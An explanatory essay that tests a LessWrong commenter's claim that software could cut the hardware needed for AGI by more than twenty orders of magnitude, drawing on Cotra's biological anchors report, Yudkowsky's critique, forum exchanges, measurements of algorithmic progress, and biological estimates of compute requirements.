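# Could better software cut the hardware needed for AGI by more than twenty orders of magnitude, and could anyone forecast it?

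## What the claim says and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Many forecasts of when AGI will arrive start with a guess at how much computation it needs, then extrapolate hardware progress to find the year when computers will reach that level. Better software complicates these forecasts because it can do the same work with less computation. In December 2021 Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, raised the possibility that software could change the amount of computation needed by more than twenty orders of magnitude, and could do so less predictably than hardware improves.

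An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so twenty orders of magnitude is a factor of 10^20. If a computer finishes a job in one second, a method that needs 10^20 times as many operations would take the same computer about three trillion years, more than two hundred times the age of the universe.

### Measuring hardware and software

Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying 3.7 by 2.1. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a machine. In *Biological Anchors*, a review of the debate in which Steiner took part, Scott Alexander (2022) gives the example of a Japanese supercomputer that performs 10^17 FLOP/s. That machine would need about 300,000 years to finish a job of 10^30 FLOP.

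Most current AI systems need hardware both for training, which fits a model to data, and for running the finished model. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky describes training a network on a million photographs labelled "dog" or "cat", with the network adjusting its internal wiring after each one. Running the finished model means giving it a new photograph and getting its answer. Training takes far more computing power than running. Alexander estimates that training the language model GPT-3 on the kind of medium-sized computer that can run it would take tens to hundreds of years.

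Hardware progress provides more operations for the same money, while software progress reduces the number of operations needed for a given result. For example, adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the total in three operations. The hardware requirement is the least computation that can reach a given level of performance with a given body of software knowledge. The software gain is the old requirement divided by the new one, which is 333 in this example. For the numbers up to a million it is about 333,000, so the gain depends on the task as well as the methods.

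### The forecast under attack

The debate began with Ajeya Cotra's report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, set out to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that later summarised the report, explains the term as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is different from AGI, though Alexander expects that an AI would have to be about as smart as a human to have that effect.

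Cotra split the problem into how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford that much. For the amount of computation she turned to biology. Her central estimate for the human brain was 10^15 FLOP/s, and she added one order of magnitude because artificial networks seemed cruder than brains. In the approach to which she gave most weight, the cost of training then follows from a formula:

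Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs to handle what a person handles in a second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and K and α are constants that determine how the amount of training data grows with P. H is the "effective horizon", roughly the length of activity the trainer must observe to tell whether an adjustment helped. Cotra thought any horizon from one second to several years was plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate for this approach ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP depending on H alone.

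To find the date, Cotra projected that better software would halve the computation needed for a fixed task every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025. Alexander pictures the result as a rising curve for what people will pay and a falling curve for what the training costs. Somebody trains the model when the two curves meet. Epoch AI reports that Cotra settled on a median of 2050. She published the work as a draft, and her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, described her particular numbers as "very much in flux".

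The model therefore included software progress, but at a modest and steady rate. A gain of twenty orders of magnitude is about 66 halvings, which would take 130 to 200 years at one halving every two to three years.

### Yudkowsky's three factors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who founded LessWrong, rejected the whole method. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, wrote his attack as an invented dialogue between himself and a line of forecasters, starting in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec had studied the retina to estimate that a brain performs about 10^13 operations per second, and had projected that supercomputers would reach that speed around 2010. They reached it in 2008, by Yudkowsky's account, and no AGI followed. (Some of his readers thought this unfair to Moravec. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had advised Cotra, read the book as pointing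 to some time between 2010 and 2030.)

According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the date of AGI depends on three factors:

- the computing power available, which rises over time;
- the knowledge available about cognition and algorithms, which also rises;
- the computing power that building an AGI takes at each level of knowledge.

Let C(t) be the hardware available in year t, K(t) the knowledge available that year, and R(K) the hardware AGI requires given knowledge K. AGI becomes possible in the first year in which C(t) is at least as large as R(K(t)). Knowledge accumulates and seldom disappears, so R(K(t)) falls over time while C(t) rises, and AGI becomes possible when the two lines cross.

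Yudkowsky maintains that people can be confident the lines will cross but can't say when, because they can plot only the rising line, hardware. Hardware has units, a price and decades of records. Knowledge has no unit, and he dismisses counting scientific papers instead as silly and easy to game. Nobody had built an AGI at any level of knowledge, so there was no known point on the curve for R. The brain provides one figure for the hardware evolution needed, but evolution's methods were unlike an engineer's. He compares using that figure to arguing that, because a brain consumes 20 watts, AGI will come when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

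The date when hardware becomes sufficient for AGI depends heavily on how much computing power AGI requires. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec defends himself by saying that an error of three orders of magnitude amounts to only ten years of Moore's Law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips. At that pace, an error of twenty orders would move the date by about 67 years if the requirement didn't change in the meantime.

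Yudkowsky has his character "OpenPhil" give an answer that was available to Cotra: the model already halves the requirement every two to three years. He replies that this describes one approach needing less computation over time, whereas the builders of AGI will probably switch to an approach that uses computation in some other way. He then applies the assumption to the past. By his reckoning, it implies that software improved by a factor of about fifty between 2006 and 2021, so a programmer with the techniques of 2006 and fifty times the computing power should have been able to reproduce any AI result of 2021. He finds this absurd. He offers no measurement, but the point has force because some older methods stopped improving however much hardware their users gave them. For a method like that, the computation needed to match modern performance may be astronomically large, or no finite amount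 may be enough, and a constant halving time cannot represent either case.

Alexander interprets the disagreement as one between ordinary algorithmic progress and paradigm shifts, meaning switches to a different kind of method. Cotra had also considered this distinction. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reprints a passage in which she separates steady improvement from "breakthrough" progress that turns an impossible training job into a feasible one. She based the steady rate mainly on a single study of image-recognition programs, and she wrote that she had given algorithmic progress less thought than any other main component of the model.

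### Steiner's comment

In the most popular comment under Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that forecasters should focus mainly on hardware. Steiner replied that a fixed chess program needs exponentially more computation for steady gains in playing strength. If work in the real world behaves similarly, he argued, cheap computing does not by itself prove that hardware drove most of the progress. Shulman answered that new algorithms also work badly on old hardware, which he took as support for a view he attributed to Christiano, that much software work consists of adapting to new scales of hardware. Steiner asked for examples, pointed out that a modern chess engine beats its predecessors on equal resources until the old machines run out of memory, and then made the remark examined here.

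In the thread under Yudkowsky's essay, Steiner's comment opens with concessions. He agrees about "the general informativeness of hardware" and adds that "absolutely software is adapting to fit our current hardware". He then says these things "can all be true even if" software can make a difference of over twenty orders of magnitude to the hardware that AGI needs, and even if software advances are "much less predictable" than hardware advances and do not simply follow them "in lockstep". Alexander's review names Steiner as the author but omits Shulman's remark and prints the comment directly after an exchange between two other people, which makes it look like a broader, free-standing objection to hardware-based forecasting.

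Steiner concedes that hardware is informative and that software adapts to it. He only supposes, with the words "even if", that the possible software gains exceed 10^20 and are hard to predict, whatever he may privately have thought. He asserts that all four propositions are compatible.

Steiner is right about compatibility, since one coherent case is enough to establish it. Suppose that the best possible software could train an AGI with 10^20 FLOP, that the crudest workable method takes 10^40, and that programmers tune every method to the machines of the day. A forecaster has no idea where in this range the next decade's software will fall, so she treats each order of magnitude as equally likely. If the largest affordable training run is 10^25 FLOP, she puts the chance that it suffices at 25 per cent. If it grows to 10^27, the chance rises to 35 per cent. She therefore learns something from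 hardware even though software makes a difference of twenty orders of magnitude and she cannot predict it.

To refute him, an opponent would have to show that the concessions rule out one of the suppositions. The best candidate is the lockstep view, which holds that software advances mostly follow new hardware and adapt to it. If every software advance arrived a fixed time after the hardware that made it worthwhile, software would be as predictable as hardware. That would threaten the claim about predictability but not the claim about size, because software's gains could still add up to twenty orders of magnitude.

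Steiner gives no estimate or derivation to support the number. He does not say whether he means the hardware for training AGI or for running it, which older software he is comparing with, or how long the improvement would take. "Can make" may refer to everything that software could ever achieve or only to what researchers will find before AGI arrives. Yudkowsky's essay describes two extremes that would give a very wide gap, though Steiner cites neither. In one, a textbook from the future explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. In the other, researchers with the knowledge of 1960 could only rerun evolution on an unimaginably powerful machine.

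### Three questions inside the comment

Two kinds of evidence bear on how large the software gain could be. Estimates of the most computation a crude method could need, and of the least any method could need, limit how large a gap better software could close. Experiments that run old and new software to the same level of performance measure how much of such a gap programmers have closed in practice. Their results can depend on the level chosen. Christiano answered Steiner with chess results in which software mattered less than hardware for reaching the playing strength of 1995 and far more for reaching that of 2015. Steiner agreed that with curves of this shape "it's hard to know what question to ask".

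The size of a gain doesn't determine whether it can be predicted. If software halved its hardware requirement every two years without fail, the total reduction would pass twenty orders of magnitude in about 133 years, and anyone could forecast it by extending the trend. A gain of only a factor of a hundred could arrive suddenly and without warning. To judge predictability, we can compare past forecasts of hardware and software progress with what then happened. Alexander found in 2026 that Cotra's report had come close on spending and the price of computation but had badly underestimated software progress. That is a single forecast, and software was the component Cotra had studied least.

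Scoring such forecasts also requires agreement on what counts as a surprise. Alexander thinks the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected has not happened yet. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply on LessWrong, argues that letting a trained model use more computation on each answer is exactly the kind of thing Yudkowsky was talking about.

Wide uncertainty about software makes hardware data less useful for forecasting, though it still has some value. In the imaginary case above, each additional order of magnitude of hardware raised the forecaster's probability by five percentage points. If she had narrowed the requirement to a range of five orders of magnitude instead of twenty, each would have raised it by twenty points as long as hardware was inside that range. How much value the hardware data loses depends on how closely software follows hardware, which researchers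 can test by running new programs on old machines and old programs on new ones.

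## Deciding what to compare: the task, the starting software and the cost

The software gain depends on the level of performance, P, that both methods have to reach. If the old method needs C_old(P) operations and the new one C_new(P), the gain is

G(P) = C_old(P) / C_new(P)

In 2020 OpenAI defined algorithmic efficiency in much the same way, as a cut in the computation needed to train a specific capability. Researchers now often call the ratio a "compute-equivalent gain".

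One can also hold the computation fixed and ask how much performance improves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways. With computation fixed, the size of the improvement depends on the units of performance. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) gives an example. If doubling the hardware adds twenty IQ points, progress looks slow. But twenty points above the smartest human might be enough to solve problems that have defeated thousands of scientists, and the same step looks enormous when measured in discoveries. G(P) avoids this difficulty because the computation needed to reach a particular ability is the same whatever units describe the ability.

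How fast software seems to improve depends on which ability one measures. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that language models got better at predicting text fairly steadily, while the length of text they could handle grew slowly until about 2022 and then rapidly.

### The level of performance

The comparison also depends on the required score. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* reports that, for one image-recognition test, how long the computation needed takes to halve can differ tenfold depending on the accuracy chosen.

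The computation a new method saves can depend on the performance target, because of the shape of the methods' scaling curves, which plot performance against computation. Many of these curves roughly follow a power law, with error proportional to C^(−α), where C is the amount of computation and the exponent α sets how quickly error falls as C grows. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line. If two methods have the same exponent, their lines are parallel, and the new method reduces the computation needed by the same factor at every level of performance. If the new method has a larger exponent, that factor grows as the target gets harder.

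Take two curves that meet at 10^15 FLOP, and let the new method's exponent be r times the old one's. To match the new method, the old one has to make up for its smaller exponent with more computation:

C_old / 10^15 = (C_new / 10^15)^r

log10 G = (r − 1) × (log10 C_new − 15)

Suppose the exponent ratio r is 1.5 and the new method reaches the target with 10^24 FLOP, nine orders of magnitude past the meeting point. The old method needs 10^28.5 FLOP, 13.5 orders past the meeting point, so the gain is 4.5 orders. For an easier target that takes the new method 10^18 FLOP, the gain is only 1.5 orders. A gain of twenty orders at 10^24 FLOP requires an r of about 3.2, and the old method would need 10^44 FLOP.

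A ratio of 3.2 is large compared with the best-studied case. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of two designs, the LSTM and the Transformer. The LSTM reads text one word at a time and was a standard choice before 2017. The Transformer is the design behind most current language models. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, a ratio of about 1.4. If all the curves met at one point, passing 3.2 would take four successive changes of that size.

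When the slopes differ, the gain also depends on whether we measure how much less computation new software needs to match an old result or how much more old software needs to match a new one. In the example with r = 1.5, the new method needs 10^21 FLOP to match the old method's best result at 10^24 FLOP, a gain of three orders of magnitude. Measured the other way, the gain was 4.5 orders. Steiner's claim is about AGI, so it concerns a part of the old curve that nobody had observed.

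Under a pure power law, error keeps falling as computation increases, but a real method's error may level off. Suppose the new method's error is (C/10^15)^(−0.1) and the old method's error is always 0.1 higher, so that no amount of computation can bring it below 0.1.

| Target error | New method needs (FLOP) | Old method needs (FLOP) | Software gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10^22 | 10^25 | 10^3 |
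| 0.11 | 10^24.6 | 10^35 | 10^10.4 |
| 0.101 | 10^25 | 10^45 | 10^20 |
| 0.1 | 10^25 | no amount is enough | infinite |

Tightening the target from 0.2 to 0.101 means the new method needs about a thousand times more compute, but it raises the gain from three orders of magnitude to twenty. A gain above 10^20 is therefore easy to produce on paper, since it requires only an old method that levels off near the target. Such a gain is weak evidence that the new method is clever.

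This also happens outside invented examples. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that the cost of reaching a fixed score is finite only if the model can reach that score at all. It sees some evidence that new models reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any running cost. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the floor separately for the LSTM and the Transformer and got nearly the same value, which keeps the gain finite. But they used less than 10^17 FLOP on any LSTM, so their experiments could not show whether LSTMs level off at a much larger scale.

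### The starting software

Changing the starting software used for comparison can change the measured rate of progress from rapid to zero. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design in which each input passes through only part of the network. Developers train each model in the series with more computation than the last, but add no new inventions. The software gain grows by about 63 per cent a year when the series is compared with LSTMs, because the gap between the two designs widens as the models get larger. When the same series is compared with ordinary Transformers, the gain stays at a factor of two, so its growth rate is zero.

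The figure of zero assumes that the benefit of mixture of experts is the same at every scale. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites later estimates in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that put the benefit at 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and 20 times at 10^20. Both come from studies in which the benefit grows with computation. If they are right, progress measured against ordinary Transformers is above zero, though the rate still depends on the choice of starting software.

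People sometimes estimate a large gain by multiplying smaller ones. This works if every gain refers to the same level of performance. If method B needs a tenth of A's computation and method C needs a tenth of B's, C needs a hundredth of A's. Multiplying can fail when researchers test improvements one at a time. Gundlach and colleagues found that the separate gains from a set of changes multiplied to 21.7, but making all the changes together gave a gain of only 7.9. They suggest that the parts of a modern design depend on one another, so removing any one does more damage than its absence did in the older design. Over a long list of inventions, such errors could add several orders of magnitude to the estimate.

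### Training, running, speed and memory

Some software changes reduce the computation needed at one stage and increase it at another. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are an example. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning helps a model as much as ten times more computation in the main stage of training, but each answer takes much more computation to produce. A single figure for "the hardware AGI needs" doesn't show this tradeoff.

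The comparison also depends on what counts as part of the training job. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the language model BERT and took 3 per cent as much computation to train. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold if BERT already exists. Someone starting from nothing would have to train BERT first, which brings the total to 103 per cent of the original computation, so they would save nothing. The comparison isn't quite at a fixed P, because the two models differ slightly in performance.

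Christiano faced a similar choice in his chess comparison. He wanted to compare only the computation that programs use while playing, so he picked a version of the engine Stockfish from before it used a neural network. Including a neural network would have added the computation its developers had used to train it.

Counting operations also leaves out speed and memory. FlashAttention, a way of organising the calculations inside a Transformer, cuts the time and energy they take without changing the number of FLOP. Measured in FLOP it is no improvement, yet it lets a company with a fixed set of machines train a larger model in the same month. Counting operations can also overstate a gain. The operations saved by modern Stockfish are of no use on an old machine that lacks the memory to load it.

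### Kosoy's tests and Xu's answer

Shulman had argued that hardware contributed more to AI progress than software, citing experiments with old and new programs. This puzzled Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher. In the exchange that *Biological Anchors* reprints, she asked whether alpha-beta search could match the Go program AlphaGo with some "not-crazy advantage in compute". She also asked whether, with such an advantage, support vector machines could match modern image recognition, and chatbots like ELIZA could match the language model GPT-3.

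The old methods in these tests respond differently to more computation. Alpha-beta search looks ahead through possible moves and skips those that cannot affect its choice. With enough operations it could search Go to the end and play perfectly, so AlphaGo's gain over it is finite, but that search would take far more computation than the world has. A support vector machine finds the best boundary between labelled examples. Kosoy specified the same training data, so once the method has found that boundary, more operations don't improve the result. ELIZA, from the 1960s, replied according to scripted rules, so a faster computer would give the same replies sooner.

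Yudkowsky had tested Cotra's steady halving time in a similar way. He reckoned it implied that methods from before the Transformer could match the 2019 language model GPT-2 with about twice the computation, and that the technology of 2006 could play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computation AlphaGo used. His objection seems to have been right for language, because extending the curves of Gundlach and colleagues to the scale of training in 2017 gives the Transformer a roughly 77-fold gain over the LSTM.

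Mark Xu, another commenter, answered Kosoy with a model in which every method has a range of computation where more of it helps, and above that range returns diminish steeply. Xu suggested that a new method may be worth only about an order of magnitude within the old method's range, though he said he had no idea whether that was true of AlphaGo. In this model, the new method is better mainly because its range extends much further.

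The history of Go programs fits this model well. According to *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors did little to improve Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, although chess programs used the extra speed to search deeper. In 2006 programmers introduced UCT, a search method that concentrates on the moves that have looked best so far, and Go programs could again benefit from more processing power.

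Xu then had to divide the credit between software and hardware. He counted a new method's greater efficiency as software progress. He counted the further improvement from giving the method more computation mainly as hardware progress, even though the algorithm had "unlocked" it.

Suppose an old method stops improving beyond 10^18 FLOP. A new method matches its best result with 10^17 FLOP and keeps improving with more compute, while the largest affordable job grows from 10^18 to 10^24 FLOP. Performance then rises from what the new method achieves with 10^17 FLOP to what it achieves with 10^24, a gain equivalent to seven orders of magnitude more compute. If we count the software change first, as Xu does, software adds one order of magnitude and larger machines add six. If we count the growth in machines first, they add nothing, because the old method cannot use the extra compute, and software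 adds all seven.

One compromise is to average over the possible orders, which gives software four and hardware three. Economists call this average a Shapley value, and Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* uses it to divide the credit for better image recognition among algorithms, computation and data.

No experiment can show which of these is correct, because they describe the same events. The choice also doesn't affect G(P). In the example, the old method can never reach the final performance, so the software gain at that performance is infinite, even though hardware gets six sevenths of the credit in Xu's count. So Shulman could be right that hardware drove most progress, and Steiner could also be right about the size of the possible gap.

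Xu's model matters more for predictability. Kosoy took it to imply that researchers always find a good method soon after the hardware for it appears, so the best available performance rises smoothly with computation. This is close to the lockstep view. She found the smoothness suspicious because she saw no reason for one relation to hold across very different algorithms. The history of Go partly supports her doubt, because for about six years Go programmers had faster machines that they could not use well.

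### What effective compute means when old methods stall

Forecasters often combine hardware and software in one number, effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the software gain since a reference year. Epoch AI warns that the simple version assumes parallel scaling curves. If the curves for the old and new methods meet at 10^15 FLOP and have an exponent ratio of 1.5, a job of 10^18 FLOP with the new method counts as 10^19.5 effective FLOP, and a job of 10^24 counts as 10^28.5. The multiplier is about 30 for the small job and 30,000 for the large one, so no single multiplier for the year is right for both.

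Xu used the same idea to defend Cotra's forecast. The method starts with a range for the "2020-FLOPS-equivalent" that transformative AI needs, then predicts how many of these units a later year's FLOP will be worth. Kosoy questioned what the unit means if 2020 methods would need an astronomical amount of computation to match later ones, since there would then be no sensible way to convert between them. One could pretend that performance keeps rising with computation along the 2020 curve, but would then need to know what level of performance corresponds to transformative AI. Elo ratings measure performance in chess, but she knew of no equivalent for the real world.

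Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough. Kosoy answered that she had asked what the quantity meant, not how large it was. Kokotajlo's post *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* offers a meaning. He imagines that in 2016 all computers become a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match, and asks whether transformative AI would arrive by the end of 2020. The probability that it would is the probability that 10^35 FLOP is enough with 2020's ideas. Besides running existing programs for longer, researchers in this scenario can build a game-playing network the size of a human brain, search through simulated brains, or try a shortened version of evolution.

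The starting software is then everything people could have built with the ideas of 2020. Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) uses a similar definition, in which experts from 2020 get roughly two to five years to experiment with the extra computation and design a training run.

This is a reasonable answer to Kosoy's question about meaning. A particular 2020 program may stall, but people with 2020's knowledge could switch to a cruder method that eventually works, so the requirement stays finite. However, nobody can measure this requirement. Kokotajlo gave a 90 per cent chance that 10^35 FLOP would be enough, while Cotra's estimates imply about 50 per cent. One reviewer of Kokotajlo's post complained that most of its examples describe how much computation goes in and leave readers to imagine what comes out. Experts given years to experiment would also have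 new ideas, so some later software progress would be counted as part of the starting software, making the measured gain smaller.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra's range for this requirement covers more than twenty orders of magnitude. The width of that range doesn't support Steiner's number, because it reflects her uncertainty about one quantity, the computation needed with 2020's methods. A software gain is the ratio of that quantity to the computation needed with better methods. That ratio could be small even if she had no idea where in the range the 2020 figure lay.

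### A checklist for claimed software gains

- What is the task, and what score do both methods have to reach?
- Did the old method reach that score, or did somebody extend its curve? If so, how far beyond the data?
- Is the starting software one fixed program, or everything that experts of the time could have built?
- Does the cost cover training or running, and does it include any other models the new method learned from?
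- Could the old machines hold the new program in memory and run it fast enough to be useful?
- If the figure is a product of several gains, do they all refer to the same score?
- If the claim is about software's share of progress, who gets the credit for improvements that needed both new software and new hardware?

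## Estimating the largest possible gap in computing needs

The largest possible gain from software is the computation that the crudest workable method needs for AGI, divided by the least that any method needs. Nobody has measured either number, but forecasters have estimated both from biology, because natural selection produced general intelligence very wastefully, while a growing child reaches it with far less computation. Estimates of AGI's hardware needs based on the brain, a lifetime of learning or evolution are called biological anchors.

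### Re-running evolution

Someone with enormous computing power but no idea how to design a mind could simulate natural selection until intelligent creatures appeared. To estimate how much computation this would take, Cotra added up the computation in every animal brain since the first neurons, which she dated to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. She used the nematode, a tiny worm with about 7,500 synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), as the typical animal. She assumed that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time and that each performed 10^4 FLOP/s.

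10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors*, gives the last two terms as 10^20 animals and 10^5 FLOP/s. The product is the same.

Counting only worms changes the estimate less than one might expect. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each together perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, and humans were absent for nearly all of those 600 million years.

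The other figure, 10^43, is less well sourced. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a character called "Somebody on the Internet" gives it in about 2006, and Yudkowsky adds in a footnote that he remembers only that the number was 10^40-something. Alexander repeats 10^43 without the footnote. Yudkowsky gives no derivation to compare with Cotra's, so the difference of two orders of magnitude between their figures doesn't reflect a disagreement about biology.

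Even 10^41 could be far too high or far too low. Cotra points out that evolution was wasteful in ways a programmer could avoid. Animal populations were as large as their habitats could support, which was probably far larger than the search for intelligence needed, and survival is a noisy test of ability. On the other hand, her estimate covers only nervous systems. Simulated animals also need a simulated world, and if each worm's surroundings took a thousand times as much computation as its brain, the total would be about 10^44. There is also a selection effect. Only planets where evolution produced intelligence have anyone to make the estimate, so Earth's history may have been unusually lucky.

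Cotra estimated a chance of about 90 per cent that, with the methods of 2020, evolution's computing budget or less would be enough. She based this partly on AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Training it took about 10^23 FLOP, less than the world's animals perform in one second. If engineers were no better than natural selection at producing intelligence, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the first animals with neurons.

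Some methods would need even more computation than evolution. The human genome holds about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, or 6 × 10^9 bits, so a programmer who tried every possible genome of that length would have about 10^1,800,000,000 to test. Alexander mentions AIXI, a theoretical design that is guaranteed to perform superbly if it has infinite computation. Measured from methods like these, the gap can be made as large as anyone likes. But the hardware requirement depends on what people know, and they have known about natural selection since the nineteenth century. If copying evolution works at all, then for anyone who knows about it, the requirement is no greater than the computation it takes to copy it.

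### Cotra's figures for neural networks and the genome

Cotra's other large estimates assume that engineers train a neural network instead of evolving one. They start from her figure of 10^16 FLOP for each second of human-equivalent activity, which she converted into a number of parameters. She noted that each parameter in a typical network takes part in 1 to 100 operations every time the network runs. The network would have to run 0.1 to 10 times a second to match the pace of human speech and reactions. She settled on about 30 operations per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than her figure for the synapses in a human brain.

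The rest depends on the effective horizon, which she split into three groups with typical lengths of about half a minute, nine hours and a year. A short horizon suits a system that learns nearly everything by predicting what comes next, as language models do. A system that had to practise learning whole new skills over months would need a long horizon.

Cotra's genome anchor keeps the 10^16 FLOP but uses only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of human DNA. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, rather than among all possible brains. With a horizon of about five years and one training example per parameter, training takes roughly 10^33 FLOP. Her full formula gives slightly more.

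She doubted the estimate based on genome size. Mice have about as much DNA as humans, so if genome size determined the cost of training, a network with the abilities of a mouse would have cost only about $2 million to train in 2020. But researchers had tried and failed to build systems that learn a new game in minutes. Alexander adds that one Japanese plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours.

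| Anchor | Median in Cotra's report (FLOP) | Figure in Alexander's review (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28, adjusted from 10^24 | 10^24 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 10^30 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 10^33 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 10^36 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^41 | 10% |

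She assigns the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that even as much computation as evolution used would not be enough. Alexander simplified the neural-network calculation to 10^30 multiplied by the horizon, so his long-horizon figure is a hundredth of hers. A gap measured from his numbers will therefore be up to two orders of magnitude too narrow.

### One human lifetime

A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra did not think engineers could match this efficiency with 2020 methods. GPT-3 had trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text and AlphaStar on about 10,000 lifetimes of play, and neither came close to a human's range of abilities. She therefore raised the median for this anchor to 10^27 FLOP. She then raised it to 10^28 because any company could already have afforded the smaller amounts and none had produced transformative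 AI with them.

Those adjustments apply to the software of 2020. For the best possible software, the unadjusted 10^24 is the better figure, since people learn with that much computation. It leaves out whatever evolution built into the newborn brain, such as a readiness to recognise faces or pick up grammar. But all of that has to fit in a genome of 750 megabytes, and a programmer who knew what it was could copy it with almost no computation.

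The brain's computing speed is much less certain than the length of a life. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, estimated it at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. One of his methods multiplies 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and then by 1 to 100 FLOP per signal.

Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), argues for the bottom of that range. He thinks 10^14 synapses is the better count and that one FLOP per signal is plenty, because some of what a synapse contributes looks like simple logic. He concludes that 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound for running AGI, by which he means a system as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. That is roughly the speed of the graphics card in an expensive gaming computer of 2023. He gives a 75 per cent chance that one such computer would be enough after engineers had spent a few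 years refining the design. His main doubt is that they might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and have to make up for it with scale.

Others put the requirement far higher. Byrnes cites a median of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s from 108 forecasters on the website Metaculus, though their question used a less demanding definition of AGI than his. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate the brain's computation at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They are 80 per cent confident that AGI's requirement will be within four orders of magnitude of the brain's.

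This disagreement affects the gap less than it seems. Suppose Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right because each synapse does a million times more computation than Cotra thought. A human lifetime then takes 10^30 FLOP. But worms have synapses too, so evolution's total rises by the same factor to 10^47, and the two are still seventeen orders of magnitude apart. Comparing a high estimate for the human brain with Cotra's original figure for evolution would wrongly shrink the gap to eleven orders. Byrnes's correction does change the gap, because it lowers the estimated number of synapses in a human brain but not in worms.

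### Yudkowsky's line between two anchors

Yudkowsky rejected estimates from biology, but for people who insisted on them he suggested a range between the computation needed to evolve brains and the computation needed to run a single brain. He supposed that, with the knowledge of 1960, building AGI would have taken about 10^43 operations, used to run a giant evolutionary tournament between programs. Researchers then learned to use gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error. He estimated that this cut the requirement by ten orders of magnitude and expected later ideas to cut it further.

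He admits that this is "nothing but a clever argument" for people whose other errors he can't correct. The gap of ten orders of magnitude also depends on whose figures one uses. The drop from 10^43 to Alexander's middle figure of 10^33 is ten orders, but the drop from Cotra's own median for evolution to her median for a medium-horizon network is only six and a half.

The line also mixes units, since evolution's computation is given as a total number of operations and the brain's as operations per second. We need a duration to compare them. Alexander uses the brain's computation over a human childhood as the lower end. At Moravec's estimate of 10^13 operations per second, a brain performs 10^22 operations in 10^9 seconds, which makes the line 21 orders of magnitude long. Steiner may have had a similar calculation in mind, but nothing in his comment shows that he did it.

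### Going below the brain

Yudkowsky is confident that a good enough designer could build a mind that uses fewer operations than a brain, mainly because neurons are slow. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has time for only about a hundred consecutive steps when it recognises something at a glance. It compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A fast processor can imitate many slow units by taking them in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some calculations need each result before the next step can begin. For such tasks, the brain may have to do a great deal of extra work that a computer could skip.

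He adds that neurons are noisy, so exact arithmetic takes many more synapses than it would transistors, and that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for its computation. The energy figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a machine could waste energy on every operation while performing no more operations than it needs. At most, it suggests that evolution leaves some inefficiencies in place. The argument from speed does bear on the number of operations, but the saving it implies could be a factor of two or a factor of a million.

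Byrnes expects only a small saving from a better-designed mind. Leaving out smell and other functions an AGI doesn't need might save a factor of two. He expects a much larger saving from rewriting the brain's methods to suit a chip, instead of simulating the neurons that carry them out. He puts this saving at perhaps a factor of a hundred, but says he does so "without justification".

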